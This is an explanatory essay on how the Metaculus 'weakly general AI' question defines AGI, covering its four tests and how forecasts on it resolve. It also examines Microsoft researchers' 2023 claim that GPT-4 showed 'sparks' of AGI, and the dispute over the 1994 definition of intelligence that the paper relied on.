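# Weak AGI and sparks of AGI: what the two terms mean and how a forecast of AGI is settled

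## Background: GPT-4, AGI and how forecasting questions work

"Weak AGI" and "sparks of AGI" are phrases about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with broad ability comparable to a human's. Weak AGI is short for "weakly general AI", the subject of a long-running question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Microsoft researchers used the phrase "sparks" of AGI in March 2023 to describe what they had seen in GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had just released.

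Both phrases came up that same month on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the risks of AI are a standing topic. On 24 March, Chris Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) reported that forecasters now expected weak AGI in a little over two years and a harder version, called simply AGI, in about ten. Leong found this concerning and wondered whether it was the "fire alarm" for AGI that some people had said would never come.

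The next day Jonathan Yan asked in the comments why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI. Microsoft had claimed "sparks" of AGI for GPT-4, and he had thought "sparks" meant something beyond "weak". Erich Grunewald answered that the Metaculus question was forecasting a specific set of conditions rather than weak AGI as such. He pasted in the conditions, which require a single system to pass four named tests, from a Turing test to an old video game. An hour earlier, David Mathers had written that AGI is a vague term and that the Metaculus definitions rest on technical benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that matter little in themselves. He added that people presume the benchmarks correlate with what they care about, such as the automation of all labour or of scientific research.

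### Language models and GPT-4

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by training. They run the network over an enormous collection of documents, have it compute which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next at each point, and adjust the numbers so that the right token gets a higher probability next time. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. To the extent that the model learns skills such as translation or algebra, it does so because they help with prediction; nobody programs in rules for them. Language models entered the argument about general intelligence because a single model can attempt any task that a user can put into words, while earlier AI products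 mostly did one job each, such as recognising speech.

A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question in ways far from what the user wanted, because questions in the documents it learned from are followed by many kinds of text. Developers therefore add a second stage, which for GPT-4 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and further training favours the kind they preferred. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-4*, that this second stage steers the model without improving its exam results, and that the model's abilities seem to come primarily from the first stage.

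OpenAI made that announcement on 14 March 2023, ten days before Leong's post. Willison (2023) quoted it on his weblog under that date. GPT-4 could accept images and text, and it answered in text. At launch, OpenAI offered the public only text input, through a paid version of the chatbot ChatGPT and a waiting list for software developers.

GPT-4's exam results drew much of the attention. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. Its other results were uneven. It reached roughly the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for postgraduate admissions. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which pupils take at secondary school, it scored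 2 out of 5, between the 8th and 22nd percentile. It solved 31 of 41 easy programming puzzles on the practice site Leetcode, but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

Some of the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data. This problem, called contamination, can inflate a score because the model may reproduce an answer it was trained on. OpenAI rescored each exam without the questions it had found in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores. Outsiders had no good way to repeat this check because OpenAI published nothing about how it had assembled the training data.

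OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-4's limits. The model's output contained made-up facts (usually called "hallucinations") and simple reasoning errors. It had little information about events after September 2021. It could process only a limited amount of text at once, about 50 pages in the larger of two versions, and it did not learn from experience, because conversations did not change the numbers that make up the model.

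### What people mean by AGI

AGI loosely means a machine that can do the same general-purpose reasoning and problem-solving as humans, whereas narrow AI does one thing, however well. Metaculus described such a machine as the original goal of the field in what appears to be an early version of its weak AGI question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* On the same page, Metaculus conceded that AGI is "rather difficult to precisely define".

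The hard part of defining AGI is specifying which tasks count and which humans to compare the system with. "Comparable to a human" could mean comparable to a typical adult or to a leading specialist. The tasks could include physical work or exclude it. A system might have to manage every task or only most of them, and it might or might not have to do so at a price someone would pay. Each choice is defensible, and people choose differently because they use the term for different purposes. For example, an economist worried about jobs cares about cost, but a philosopher of mind can ignore it.

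Forecasts published in 2026 still differ on these points. Lee (2026) compared several of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean-language essay whose title asks whether the forecast "AGI 2027" can ever be scored. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions with AGI in 2027 but did not define AGI. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The panel's median date was 2050. For weak AGI, Metaculus set tests that a typical college-educated person could complete easily. The three forecasts have nearly the same name, but a reader learns very little from comparing their dates without their definitions.

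### Turning a vague notion into a checkable one

To forecast something vague, one first has to replace it with something that can be checked, called an operationalization. For example, most people who hope for a white Christmas in Britain picture fields and roofs under snow, but bookmakers who take bets on it need a rule. The Met Office, the national weather service, counts a Christmas as white if one snowflake is observed falling somewhere in the UK during the 24 hours of 25 December (*Will it be a white Christmas?*). It once applied the test at a single building in London, and added sites as the betting grew.

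The rule used to settle a question also affects the answer. The Independent reported that, by the snowflake test, more than half of all Christmas Days since 1960 have been white. Widespread snow on the ground, which is how people picture a white Christmas, occurred only four times in that period, in 1981, 1995, 2009 and 2010. The counts differ because the snowflake test, though clear and easy to apply, only roughly matches the original idea.

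The weak AGI question came about in the same way. Its text cites surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely. In one, half gave 2040 or earlier as the date by which there would be a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence", and a fifth gave 2100 or later. The question's author wanted a narrower range, so they chose a definition closer to established benchmarks, which they said set "an arguably somewhat lower bar". The current version of the question has the same four tests as an apparently older one, but a system that passes them is now called the first "weakly general AI" system rather than "an artificial general intelligence".

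### How a Metaculus question works

Metaculus is a website where anyone can sign up and make forecasts. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that forecasters don't buy shares or stake money, as they would in a betting market. Instead, they get scores for accuracy, and some tournaments pay prizes.

Each question has a title, some background and a set of resolution criteria, which are the written conditions under which the question counts as answered. Resolving a question means declaring it answered and fixing the outcome. In its user guide, Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract because they set out what everyone has agreed to be scored on. The background provides information, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. A better question would be what score the country will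 get for 2050 in a named index of political freedom.

On a yes-or-no question, each forecaster enters a probability. The site combines these into a community prediction by taking the median, the middle value when the forecasts are sorted, with more weight on recent forecasts. A median is useful because one extreme forecast cannot move it far. In the guide's example, three forecasters enter 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. It would still be 60% if the lowest forecast were 1%.

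For a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates, higher where the event seems more likely. The curve can have several peaks if the event seems likely in separate periods. The score depends on the curve's height at the date that turns out to be correct. Metaculus combines the individual curves into one distribution and summarises it with three dates. The combined forecast gives a 25% chance that the event will have happened by the lower quartile, 50% by the median and 75% by the upper quartile.

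In July 2025, for instance, 1,663 people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The lower quartile was 28 December 2025, the median 2 May 2027 and the upper quartile 9 May 2030. The headline date was the median, which means that forecasters gave even odds of weak AGI arriving before or after that day, not that they expected it in May 2027. They put a quarter of the probability after May 2030 and 1.5% after the year 2200. The distribution is lopsided because weak AGI could arrive much later than the median but not much earlier. The second quarter of the probability covers sixteen months, while the third covers three years. Metaculus still listed the question as open in 2026. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, since forecasters had put a 75% chance on dates after December 2025.

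Commenters on Leong's post disagreed about how far to trust such numbers. Guy Raveh wrote that Metaculus forecasts about AGI were no more reliable than chance. Vasco Grilo replied with Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over many questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Community predictions made a year before resolution averaged 0.145 across all topics, clearly better than always answering 50%, but 0.254 on AI questions, very slightly worse. The AI figure supports Raveh's claim only weakly, because it rests on 13 questions. It also concerns yes-or-no questions, while the weak AGI question asks for a date perhaps years off and will resolve only once.

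### Why the date is that of the announcement

Leong cautioned that these are dates by which the systems are publicly known, "not the date until they exist". Under the resolution criteria, the date that counts is the first on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report describes the system and its capabilities.

Questions use the date of announcement because forecasters and those who resolve the questions cannot inspect a company's unreleased systems, so they often could not establish when a system first existed. The gap between the two dates can be considerable. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's second stage of training and on tests by outside experts before it announced the model, so some version must have existed by about September 2022. Anyone forecasting an announcement date must therefore estimate both how fast the technology moves and how long its makers wait before announcing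 it.

The third date, when somebody decides that the criteria have been met, may come much later and does not count. If the judges agree that a system described two years earlier had passed all four tests, the question resolves to the earlier date. The correct answer can therefore be a date in the past while people are still forecasting.

### Thresholds and grades

The white Christmas rule is a threshold definition, which a given Christmas either meets or fails. A graded definition would give each Christmas a level or a score, such as the share of weather stations that recorded snow. Under the threshold rule, 2023 was a white Christmas just as 2010 was. A graded measure would rate 2023 low, since 11% of stations recorded falling snow and none reported any lying on the ground.

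AGI has both threshold and graded definitions. Forecasting sites need a threshold because it can be given a date, but a threshold treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. A system that passes three of the four weak AGI tests fails to qualify, just like one that passes none. A graded definition preserves the difference between those systems but leaves open how much is enough to count as AGI.

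In March 2023, Microsoft's researchers saw sparks of AGI in GPT-4, a model that people could already use, while forecasters on Metaculus gave at most a 50% chance that even weak AGI would be announced within two years. The two groups may have disagreed about GPT-4, or they may have been talking about different things.

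## The Metaculus definition of weakly general AI

The forecasters on Metaculus were predicting when an AI system would first meet a half-page definition. Anthony (2020) posted the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020 and left it open until 2200. It defines a weakly general AI as a single unified software system that can pass four tests, in conversation, common sense, school mathematics and a video game.

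### The four tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge may bring up anything, so the game tests a wide range of abilities, and a judge who finds a weakness can keep probing it.

Turing tests vary greatly in difficulty, so Anthony named a standard. The system must reliably pass a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran until 2019. No chatbot ever won the silver. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructed the rules from archived pages about the 2018 contest. The finals had four judges, four chatbots, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one chatbot and one human for 25 minutes.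 A chatbot that fooled half the judges would win silver. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, an explainer for general readers, gives the condition as convincing judges that the human is the AI. The two conditions are probably equivalent, because a judge who has to identify the human in each pair and picks the chatbot has mistaken the human for a machine.

A chatbot that imitated a human perfectly could still miss the medal by chance. If the four judges could do no better than guess, it would have a 1/2 chance of fooling each one and an 11/16 chance, or about 69%, of fooling at least two. It would fail almost a third of the time, so "reliably" can't mean winning every such contest. The criteria don't specify a success rate.

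The test also measures how human a system seems, which is different from how capable it is. Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, Worswick pointed out that a chatbot that knew the exact population of Norway would not seem very human, because most people don't know it.

Anthony's wording refers to a type of test and not to the Loebner Prize itself, so somebody can still run an equivalent test even though the contest ended after its organisers dropped the panel of judges in 2019. A separate Metaculus question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". Whoever runs an equivalent test for weak AGI has to decide how expert the judges should be. Metaculus administrators have said that they have in mind adversarial questioning by reasonably well-informed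 judges, which they inferred from old transcripts in which judges put Winograd schemas to the chatbots.

The second test uses Winograd schemas. A schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that refers to something different when one word changes. The original example is from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" are the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader needs to know something about councils and protests to tell who "they" are. In 2012 Hector Levesque, also a computer scientist, proposed a test made of such sentences as an improvement on the Turing test. A machine can't pass it by joking or inventing a persona, and it can be marked without human judges.

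Good schemas are hard to write. If the sentence is "The women stopped taking pills because they were pregnant", a program can work out what "they" refers to just from the fact that pills don't get pregnant. Such shortcuts help explain why Anthony asked for a "robust" version. A language model had already scored 90.1% on the original set in 2019, after training on similar sentences. Anthony's example of a robust version was WinoGrande, a harder set of about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank problems from the same year, but he also allowed any comparable set on which people score at least 90%. The pass mark is also 90%, which a system would reach on average by solving 80% of the problems and guessing the rest, since each has two possible answers.

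The mathematics test uses a paper from about 2015 to 2020 of the SAT, an American university admissions exam. The system must match the 75th percentile of that year's students, which in 2016 meant 600 out of 800. It gets only images of the pages, so it has to read the graphs and diagrams as well as solve the problems. About three quarters of students score below the pass mark, which is hard to reconcile with Anthony's claim that a typical college-educated person could easily complete every test.

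Anthony also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though he allowed other collections of maths problems. The limit guarded against contamination, but outsiders could hardly have checked it because developers rarely publish their training data. If that data includes much of the web, it very probably contains more than ten SAT papers.

The last test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s in which an explorer collects keys and dodges traps in an underground maze. The system must learn the game and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen image and the standard controls. Many game-playing programs learn by trial and error, repeating whatever raised their score. This works badly here because a player must make a long run of correct moves before scoring anything, so random attempts teach a program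 almost nothing. The game therefore tests exploration, and the time limit means it also tests learning speed. At 60 images a second, 100 hours comes to 21.6 million images, so a system can't make up for poor exploration with years of simulated play. The limit doesn't cover reading, so a system that had read a walkthrough of the game during training would apparently qualify, although Anthony restricted this kind of preparation for the SAT.

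### The "unified" clause

Four single-purpose programs could conceivably each pass one of these tests, so Anthony required the system to be unified. For example, he wrote that it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while playing the game.

Anthony added in brackets that he wasn't really asking for introspection with this requirement, only ruling out a set of sub-systems "cobbled together" for tasks like these. The criteria also don't require the system's explanation to be a true account of how it reached its answer. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* therefore overstated the requirement when it said the system must be able to explain how it works.

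A harder case is a developer who fine-tunes one language model (trains it further) on each test separately: chat transcripts, then Winograd schemas, then maths problems, then Montezuma's Revenge. Whether the result fits the wording depends on how the developer puts it together. The wording excludes a system in which each round of training produces a separate copy of the model and a small program picks the right copy for each task. In that case the developer has cobbled together four sub-systems, and the copy that chats has no access to what the copy that plays the game is doing.

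Now suppose that every round of training adjusts the same set of numbers. This version probably satisfies the wording of the criteria, because it is a single network with no separate sub-systems, and the network that plays the game can also talk about it. The criteria don't forbid training for the tests. Anthony expected some, since the system has to "learn" the game and may practise on other maths problems.

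A network trained for the four tasks doesn't satisfy the purpose of the question. Anthony wanted "a single system applicable to many problems", and such a network may be good only at those four. Fine-tuning on one task can even make a model worse at dissimilar ones. Defenders of the question reply that the tests are so different that any single system able to pass them all would have to be general. That is plausible for a system built for other purposes, but less so for one whose developer set out to pass these tests. A strict judge could test the system on something else, such as a different Atari game. The criteria don't provide for such a check, though the words "applicable to many problems" might justify one.

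### Changes to the text and the procedure for resolving it

The oldest version of the question appears to be an undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which has the clause about unity but not yet the word "weakly". It set a "somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question, about machines reaching parity with humans in a particular adversarial test.

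The new name was in use by 19 April 2022, when a blog post, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), quoted the writer Scott Alexander's explanation of "weakly general AI" as a single system that can do a number of impressive things. Alexander added that AI couldn't do them yet, and that a system that could wouldn't necessarily be fully equivalent to a human.

The remark about a lower bar was gone by March 2023. It is missing from a copy from that month, which a news feed labelled as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). That copy still has the limit on SAT exams, as do the criteria that Erich Grunewald pasted under Leong's post the same month. The limit was gone from the Metaculus page by March 2026, but the date of its removal is less certain. People still cited it in online arguments in 2024. An October 2024 version of *How would we evaluate if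 an AI is an AGI?* lists the SAT test without the limit, but that version is a paraphrase and may have omitted the detail.

The new name changed how people would read the answer, but not the conditions for resolving the question. Dropping the SAT limit, however, made the test easier. Anyone who had forecast a late date because they expected no developer to keep SAT papers out of its training data had reason to feel cheated.

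Both old copies give the same procedure for resolving the question, which accepts two kinds of evidence. Somebody can demonstrate the system meeting the criteria, or its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system is able to. The second option allows the question to resolve without anyone outside the company seeing a test. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he picks "in good faith" decide by majority vote. The criteria set no deadline for the vote and don't specify what evidence the three must examine.

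### What passing all four implies for the forecast

Because one system has to pass every test, the question can't resolve to a date before the last test falls. For each test, take the date on which someone first publicly described a system that can pass it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these dates were 2023 for the Winograd schemas, 2024 for the SAT, 2026 for the Turing test and 2028 for Montezuma's Revenge. A system that passes all four can, among other things, explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, so nobody can have described it before 2028. If T₁ to T₄ are the four dates and T is the resolution date, then

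T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

T can be much later than 2028 because the four dates may come from four different systems, and somebody would still have to build a single system that does all four tasks.

The chance that one system passes all four tests by a given date can't exceed the lowest chance for any single test. The table gives invented chances that some system will have passed each test by the end of a certain year. It assumes that fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely, so the overall chance for each test is the average of its chances under fast and slow progress.

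| Test | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| SAT mathematics | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Turing test | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A forecaster who treats the tests as independent multiplies the overall figures and gets 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 0.26, or 26%. But the tests are hardly independent, because the same advances in AI would help with several of them. A better method is to multiply within each column and then average the two results, which assumes independence only once the pace of progress is known. With fast progress, the chance of all four is 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With slow progress, it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04. The average is 38%, even though the overall chance for each test hasn't changed. However closely the tests are linked, the figure can't go above 50%,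 the chance for Montezuma's Revenge, which is the least likely of the four.

Even 38% is too high for weak AGI, because it includes cases where different systems pass different tests. If there is a 70% chance that a single system can pass all four tests once each has been passed, the probability of weak AGI is 0.38 × 0.7, or about 27%.

The same reasoning can be used to check real forecasts. In May 2023, when *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* appeared, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by July 2024. Anyone who accepted that figure also had to give at least a 25% chance that a chatbot would meet the Loebner silver standard by then. The post's author found this hard to imagine, having seen that an unpractised judge could typically unmask a chatbot in two minutes. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, covers only that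 test, and its community forecast was 60% in December 2024. If both questions mean the same Turing test, a forecaster who agreed with that figure could consistently give weak AGI by 2026 a chance of at most 60%.

People disagree about which test is the hardest. The LessWrong post names the Turing test because it is the only one with an opponent who adapts. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, someone bet 500 on "no" in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. A forecaster doesn't have to settle the disagreement, because a low probability of meeting any one requirement means a low probability of meeting them all.

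### Other meanings of "weak"

"Weak AI" is an older phrase with a different meaning. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. His concern was whether a program understands anything, not how much it can do. He held that running a program is never enough for understanding, so he would not have accepted that a system understands anything just because it passed all four Metaculus tests.

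Some people also use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, such as a chess program. Weakly general AI is close to the opposite, because "weakly" qualifies "general" and the unity clause is meant to exclude collections of narrow programs.

"Weak AGI" has a second use. In his online notes, Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it almost always did at least as well as a well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks. He noted that Metaculus had stronger criteria for weak AGI. By his standard, weak AGI already existed while Metaculus forecasters were still waiting for it, and neither was mistaken about GPT-4. Jonathan Yan's puzzle about whether "sparks" of AGI should count for more than "weak" AGI also arises from differences in how the terms are used. On Metaculus, "weakly general" is only the name of a list of tests, not a point on a scale shared with "sparks".

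### Are the four tests worth forecasting?

In a comment on Leong's post, David Mathers objected that the tests are only proxies for what people care about, such as automating labour or research. The criteria don't require a system to be able to do either.

The proxies could mislead in either direction. All four consist of fairly short tasks, so a system might pass them and still be unable to do an office job, where a single task can take weeks. A far more capable system might fail because of how it responds to certain requests. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon and the chatbot explains why it can't help, the judge knows that it is a machine. Developers have good reasons to keep that behaviour, however capable the chatbot becomes. Montezuma's Revenge could also go unbeaten for some time just because no company has much to gain from beating it.

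The best argument for proxies like these is that vaguer questions are worse. The Manifold market on weak AGI was to resolve by whether industry experts agreed that it had arrived, and one would-be bettor refused to take part because they considered "industry experts" biased. Forecasters asked about a vague event also end up forecasting specific ones. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that forecasting a "point of no return" in AI development involves forecasting narrower events.

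It is also hard to write a question about the thing that matters. Another Metaculus question asks about AI that can build AI, which is much closer to Mathers's example of automated research. It resolves when an AI could, on request, build a programming system that can itself write a deep-learning system for transcribing speech from scratch. Some commenters have argued that this has already happened, because a coding model can copy a standard training script and run it on public recordings. Copying a script would be far from doing research. Whoever wrote the question presumably wanted the AI to design something new, but the condition doesn't mention novelty.

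Mathers was right that a date for weak AGI is not a date for the automation of labour, but dropping the proxies wouldn't produce a better date. How much we could infer from a pass depends on what the system was built to do. If a developer built it for other purposes and it passed all four tests, it could very likely do many other things too. There would be much less reason to think so if the developer had trained it for these tests, but the question would probably still resolve.

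## What Microsoft's researchers claimed when they wrote of sparks of AGI

Just over a week after OpenAI announced GPT-4, fourteen Microsoft researchers, including Bubeck and Chandrasekaran, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper about their experiments with the model. They wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed" as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

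This claim is weaker than it may sound. The paper calls GPT-4 "early" and "incomplete", which concedes that it fell short of AGI. It also says only that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed" this way, so other people could reasonably disagree.

Elsewhere the researchers were bolder, claiming that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM belonged to a new group of language models with more general intelligence than earlier AI. They also wrote that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence", which Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, took to be the paper's core claim. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, dropped most of the hedges when discussing the paper that month on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" and said he had never thought he would live to see a real artificial intelligence.

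### The version they tested

Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and its researchers got access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Although the paper's abstract lists "vision" among the fields in which GPT-4 could solve difficult tasks, their version handled only text and couldn't look at pictures. It could write code that drew them, and Bubeck was especially struck by a unicorn it drew this way.

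The researchers typed prompts into GPT-4 and studied its answers. They didn't know exactly what data OpenAI had trained it on, so they couldn't tell which published test questions the data included. Bubeck gave this as one reason for not relying on standard benchmarks, the other being that they were too easy for GPT-4. The team preferred to invent tasks that they thought nobody had put online, and largely relied on their own judgement of the results.

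The paper's subtitle is "Early experiments with GPT-4". On the podcast, host Ashley Llorens gave it as "Experiments with an early version of GPT-4", which may have been a working title or a slip. Llorens's wording is more informative, because OpenAI released a later version of the model to the public.

### The definition of intelligence

Bubeck said on the podcast that intelligence is very hard to define, though "we recognize it when we see it". For the paper, the team borrowed a definition from an editorial that 52 academics had signed in the Wall Street Journal in December 1994. It defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves seven listed abilities, "among other things". The definition treats intelligence as a capacity to make sense of one's surroundings that is deeper than book-learning or being good at tests.

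The researchers chose topics that roughly covered the seven abilities. The match is loose in places because they organised the paper by subject, such as coding, mathematics and games.

| Ability in the 1994 definition | Where the researchers looked for it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mathematics and coding | Present but uneven |
| Planning | Games, tools, and puzzles that require looking ahead | Largely missing |
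| Solving problems | Games and the use of tools | Present |
| Thinking abstractly | Mathematics and coding | Present |
| Comprehending complex ideas | Summaries, translation and questions from many fields | Present |
| Learning quickly | Games and unfamiliar tools | Present in part, within one session |
| Learning from experience | Games and unfamiliar tools | Missing between sessions |

The researchers devoted a section to planning. They thought GPT-4's trouble with it was probably a direct consequence of generating answers one token at a time. In Bubeck's favourite example, GPT-4 has to change one digit in a sum to get a different total. A person would try several changes before answering, but GPT-4 chose a digit more or less at random. The wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, so it generated a justification for the mistake.

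GPT-4 did better at arithmetic when the researchers asked it to write down the intermediate steps, so some of its apparent inability to plan may have come from not writing out its work. But a user who tells the model to work step by step has already done some of the planning for it.

GPT-4's learning was also limited, because each session started from nothing. Bubeck said that you could invent a software tool, describe it in ordinary English, and watch GPT-4 use it correctly, but you would have to explain it again the next day. Memory isn't one of the seven abilities in the 1994 definition, probably because the definition was about people, and nearly everyone remembers something of the day before.

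### What the researchers thought was missing

The researchers ended by listing shortcomings that a more general system would need to overcome. GPT-4 had no long-term memory, did not keep learning after training, and did not adapt to a particular person or organisation. It couldn't plan ahead or make conceptual leaps. Its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, and a small change in the wording of a question could change its answer. It also reproduced fallacies and biases found in human writing. People could not see how it reached its answers, which were not always consistent with one another.

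Not everything on the list is necessary for general intelligence. People have many biases, for example, and their reasoning can't be read from their brains. Memory and learning are more plausibly necessary. On the podcast, Llorens distinguished "lowercase" AGI, meaning AI that is becoming more general, from the "capital letter" AGI that the field had long pursued. Bubeck said GPT-4 was only lowercase AGI because it lacked memory and couldn't easily learn new concepts. He thought it would qualify as capital-letter AGI if it could do both.

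The researchers also weren't sure how to supply what was missing. In the abstract they raised "the possible need for pursuing a new paradigm that moves beyond next-word prediction". Bubeck suspected that next-word prediction was good enough to train an intelligent system, but that the system would need something extra when it wrote its answers, so that it could plan and go back over its mistakes.

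### From many abilities to an early AGI

The paper's argument can be set out in three lines:

1. General intelligence consists of a set of abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning.
2. GPT-4 shows many of these abilities, at or near human level, in fields as different as mathematics, medicine and law.
3. GPT-4 can therefore reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete AGI.

The evidence for line 2 is GPT-4's performance on tasks, but good performance doesn't show the same thing in a machine as in a person. Bubeck made this point himself. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers, and on one site's Amazon interview it scored higher than every human user. But he thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it, because the interview doesn't test whether a candidate will remember anything the next day, which can be taken for granted with people.

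People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. This lets you infer a lot about a person's other abilities from a few good results. You can infer less from the same results about GPT-4, which, according to Bubeck, could solve mathematical problems at the level of an international olympiad and then make a primary-school mistake in adding two numbers. Psychologists have long argued about *g*, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that responses to the sparks paper divided along similar lines. It also found that people in AI have mostly argued about general intelligence without referring to the research on human intelligence.

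Line 3 follows from line 2 only if a system with many of the abilities is an early version of a system with all of them, which isn't always true. Balloons carried passengers more than a century before aeroplanes did, but a balloon isn't an early aeroplane, because nobody got to the aeroplane by improving balloons. Although the gliders that the Wright brothers flew before 1903 had no engine, they can fairly be called early aeroplanes, since the brothers only had to add an engine and propellers to much the same design.

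GPT-4 was an early version of AGI if developers can get there by adding memory and planning to a language model. If they have to start again with a different kind of system, it was only an impressive machine that did many of the same things. The researchers hadn't ruled this out, since they wrote that a new paradigm might be needed. They could show that GPT-4 resembled an AGI in many ways, but in March 2023 nobody could know whether it was on the way to one.

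"Early version" might mean only that GPT-4 already had general intelligence of a limited kind, which would avoid this difficulty. A woman who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury can still reason about whatever is in front of her, and few people would say that she had lost her general intelligence. Andy Matuschak's description of GPT-4 as an "amnesiac" AGI fits this view. But GPT-4 had trouble with planning as well as memory, and the comparison is weaker for planning.

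### The dispute over the 1994 definition

The 1994 editorial had a political purpose. Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, wrote it in response to criticism of *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book of the same year. The criticism was largely about race. The editorial lists 25 conclusions that Gottfredson presented as mainstream, several of them about differences in average IQ between racial groups. It supported the book's suggestion that these differences might be partly genetic, a view that mainstream science now rejects.

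Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of claims about AI, traced the paper's definition to Gottfredson in April 2023 on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They wrote in Live Science's *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst* that Microsoft's researchers had cited the editorial in an earlier version of the paper, then removed both the citation and the definition after learning of the context. They were still dissatisfied with the revised paper, writing that it had only a preliminary definition of general intelligence, with no references to psychology or cognitive neuroscience.

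In the paper's defence, a definition can be useful whoever wrote it. The seven abilities have nothing to do with race, and one could compile a similar list from other sources. The editorial had also circulated among AI researchers for years. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) cites it, for example, so Microsoft's team may have come across it without knowing its history.

This defends the wording, but the researchers' appeal to the authority of the 52 signatories is harder to defend. Gottfredson had invited 131 people to sign and gave them no chance to revise the text. Forty-eight refused and 31 ignored the request. Only seven of those who refused said that the statement did not represent the mainstream, so the refusals don't show that most experts disagreed with it. Still, Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association who refused to sign,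 counted just ten measurement experts among the signatories. They also included an ecologist and an anthropologist, so the usual description of them as "52 psychologists" is wrong. One signatory, John Carroll, later reviewed the attempts to define intelligence and found no agreement.

Citing a different source might not have helped much. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), people define intelligence and AGI differently because they value different things. Someone who cares most about learning will give more weight to what GPT-4 lacked than someone who cares most about breadth of knowledge, and no expert statement can settle which of them is right.

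The researchers kept the paper's conclusion after dropping the definition, and the abstract on Microsoft's website is the same one readers were quoting in March 2023. But their argument became weaker. The claim that GPT-4 has many of the abilities that make up intelligence depends on a list of those abilities, and the researchers had withdrawn the source of their list.

### Vagueness and commercial interest

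Marcus thought the claim was too vague to be worth much. He asked whether a calculator, Siri, or the simple 1960s chatbot Eliza could count as an early and incomplete AGI. The researchers could rule out the calculator because it does one thing and GPT-4 does a great many, but that wouldn't establish where sparks begin. They put ChatGPT and PaLM in the same group of more general models as GPT-4, but also wrote that GPT-4 often vastly surpassed ChatGPT, so a reader can't tell whether ChatGPT had sparks too.

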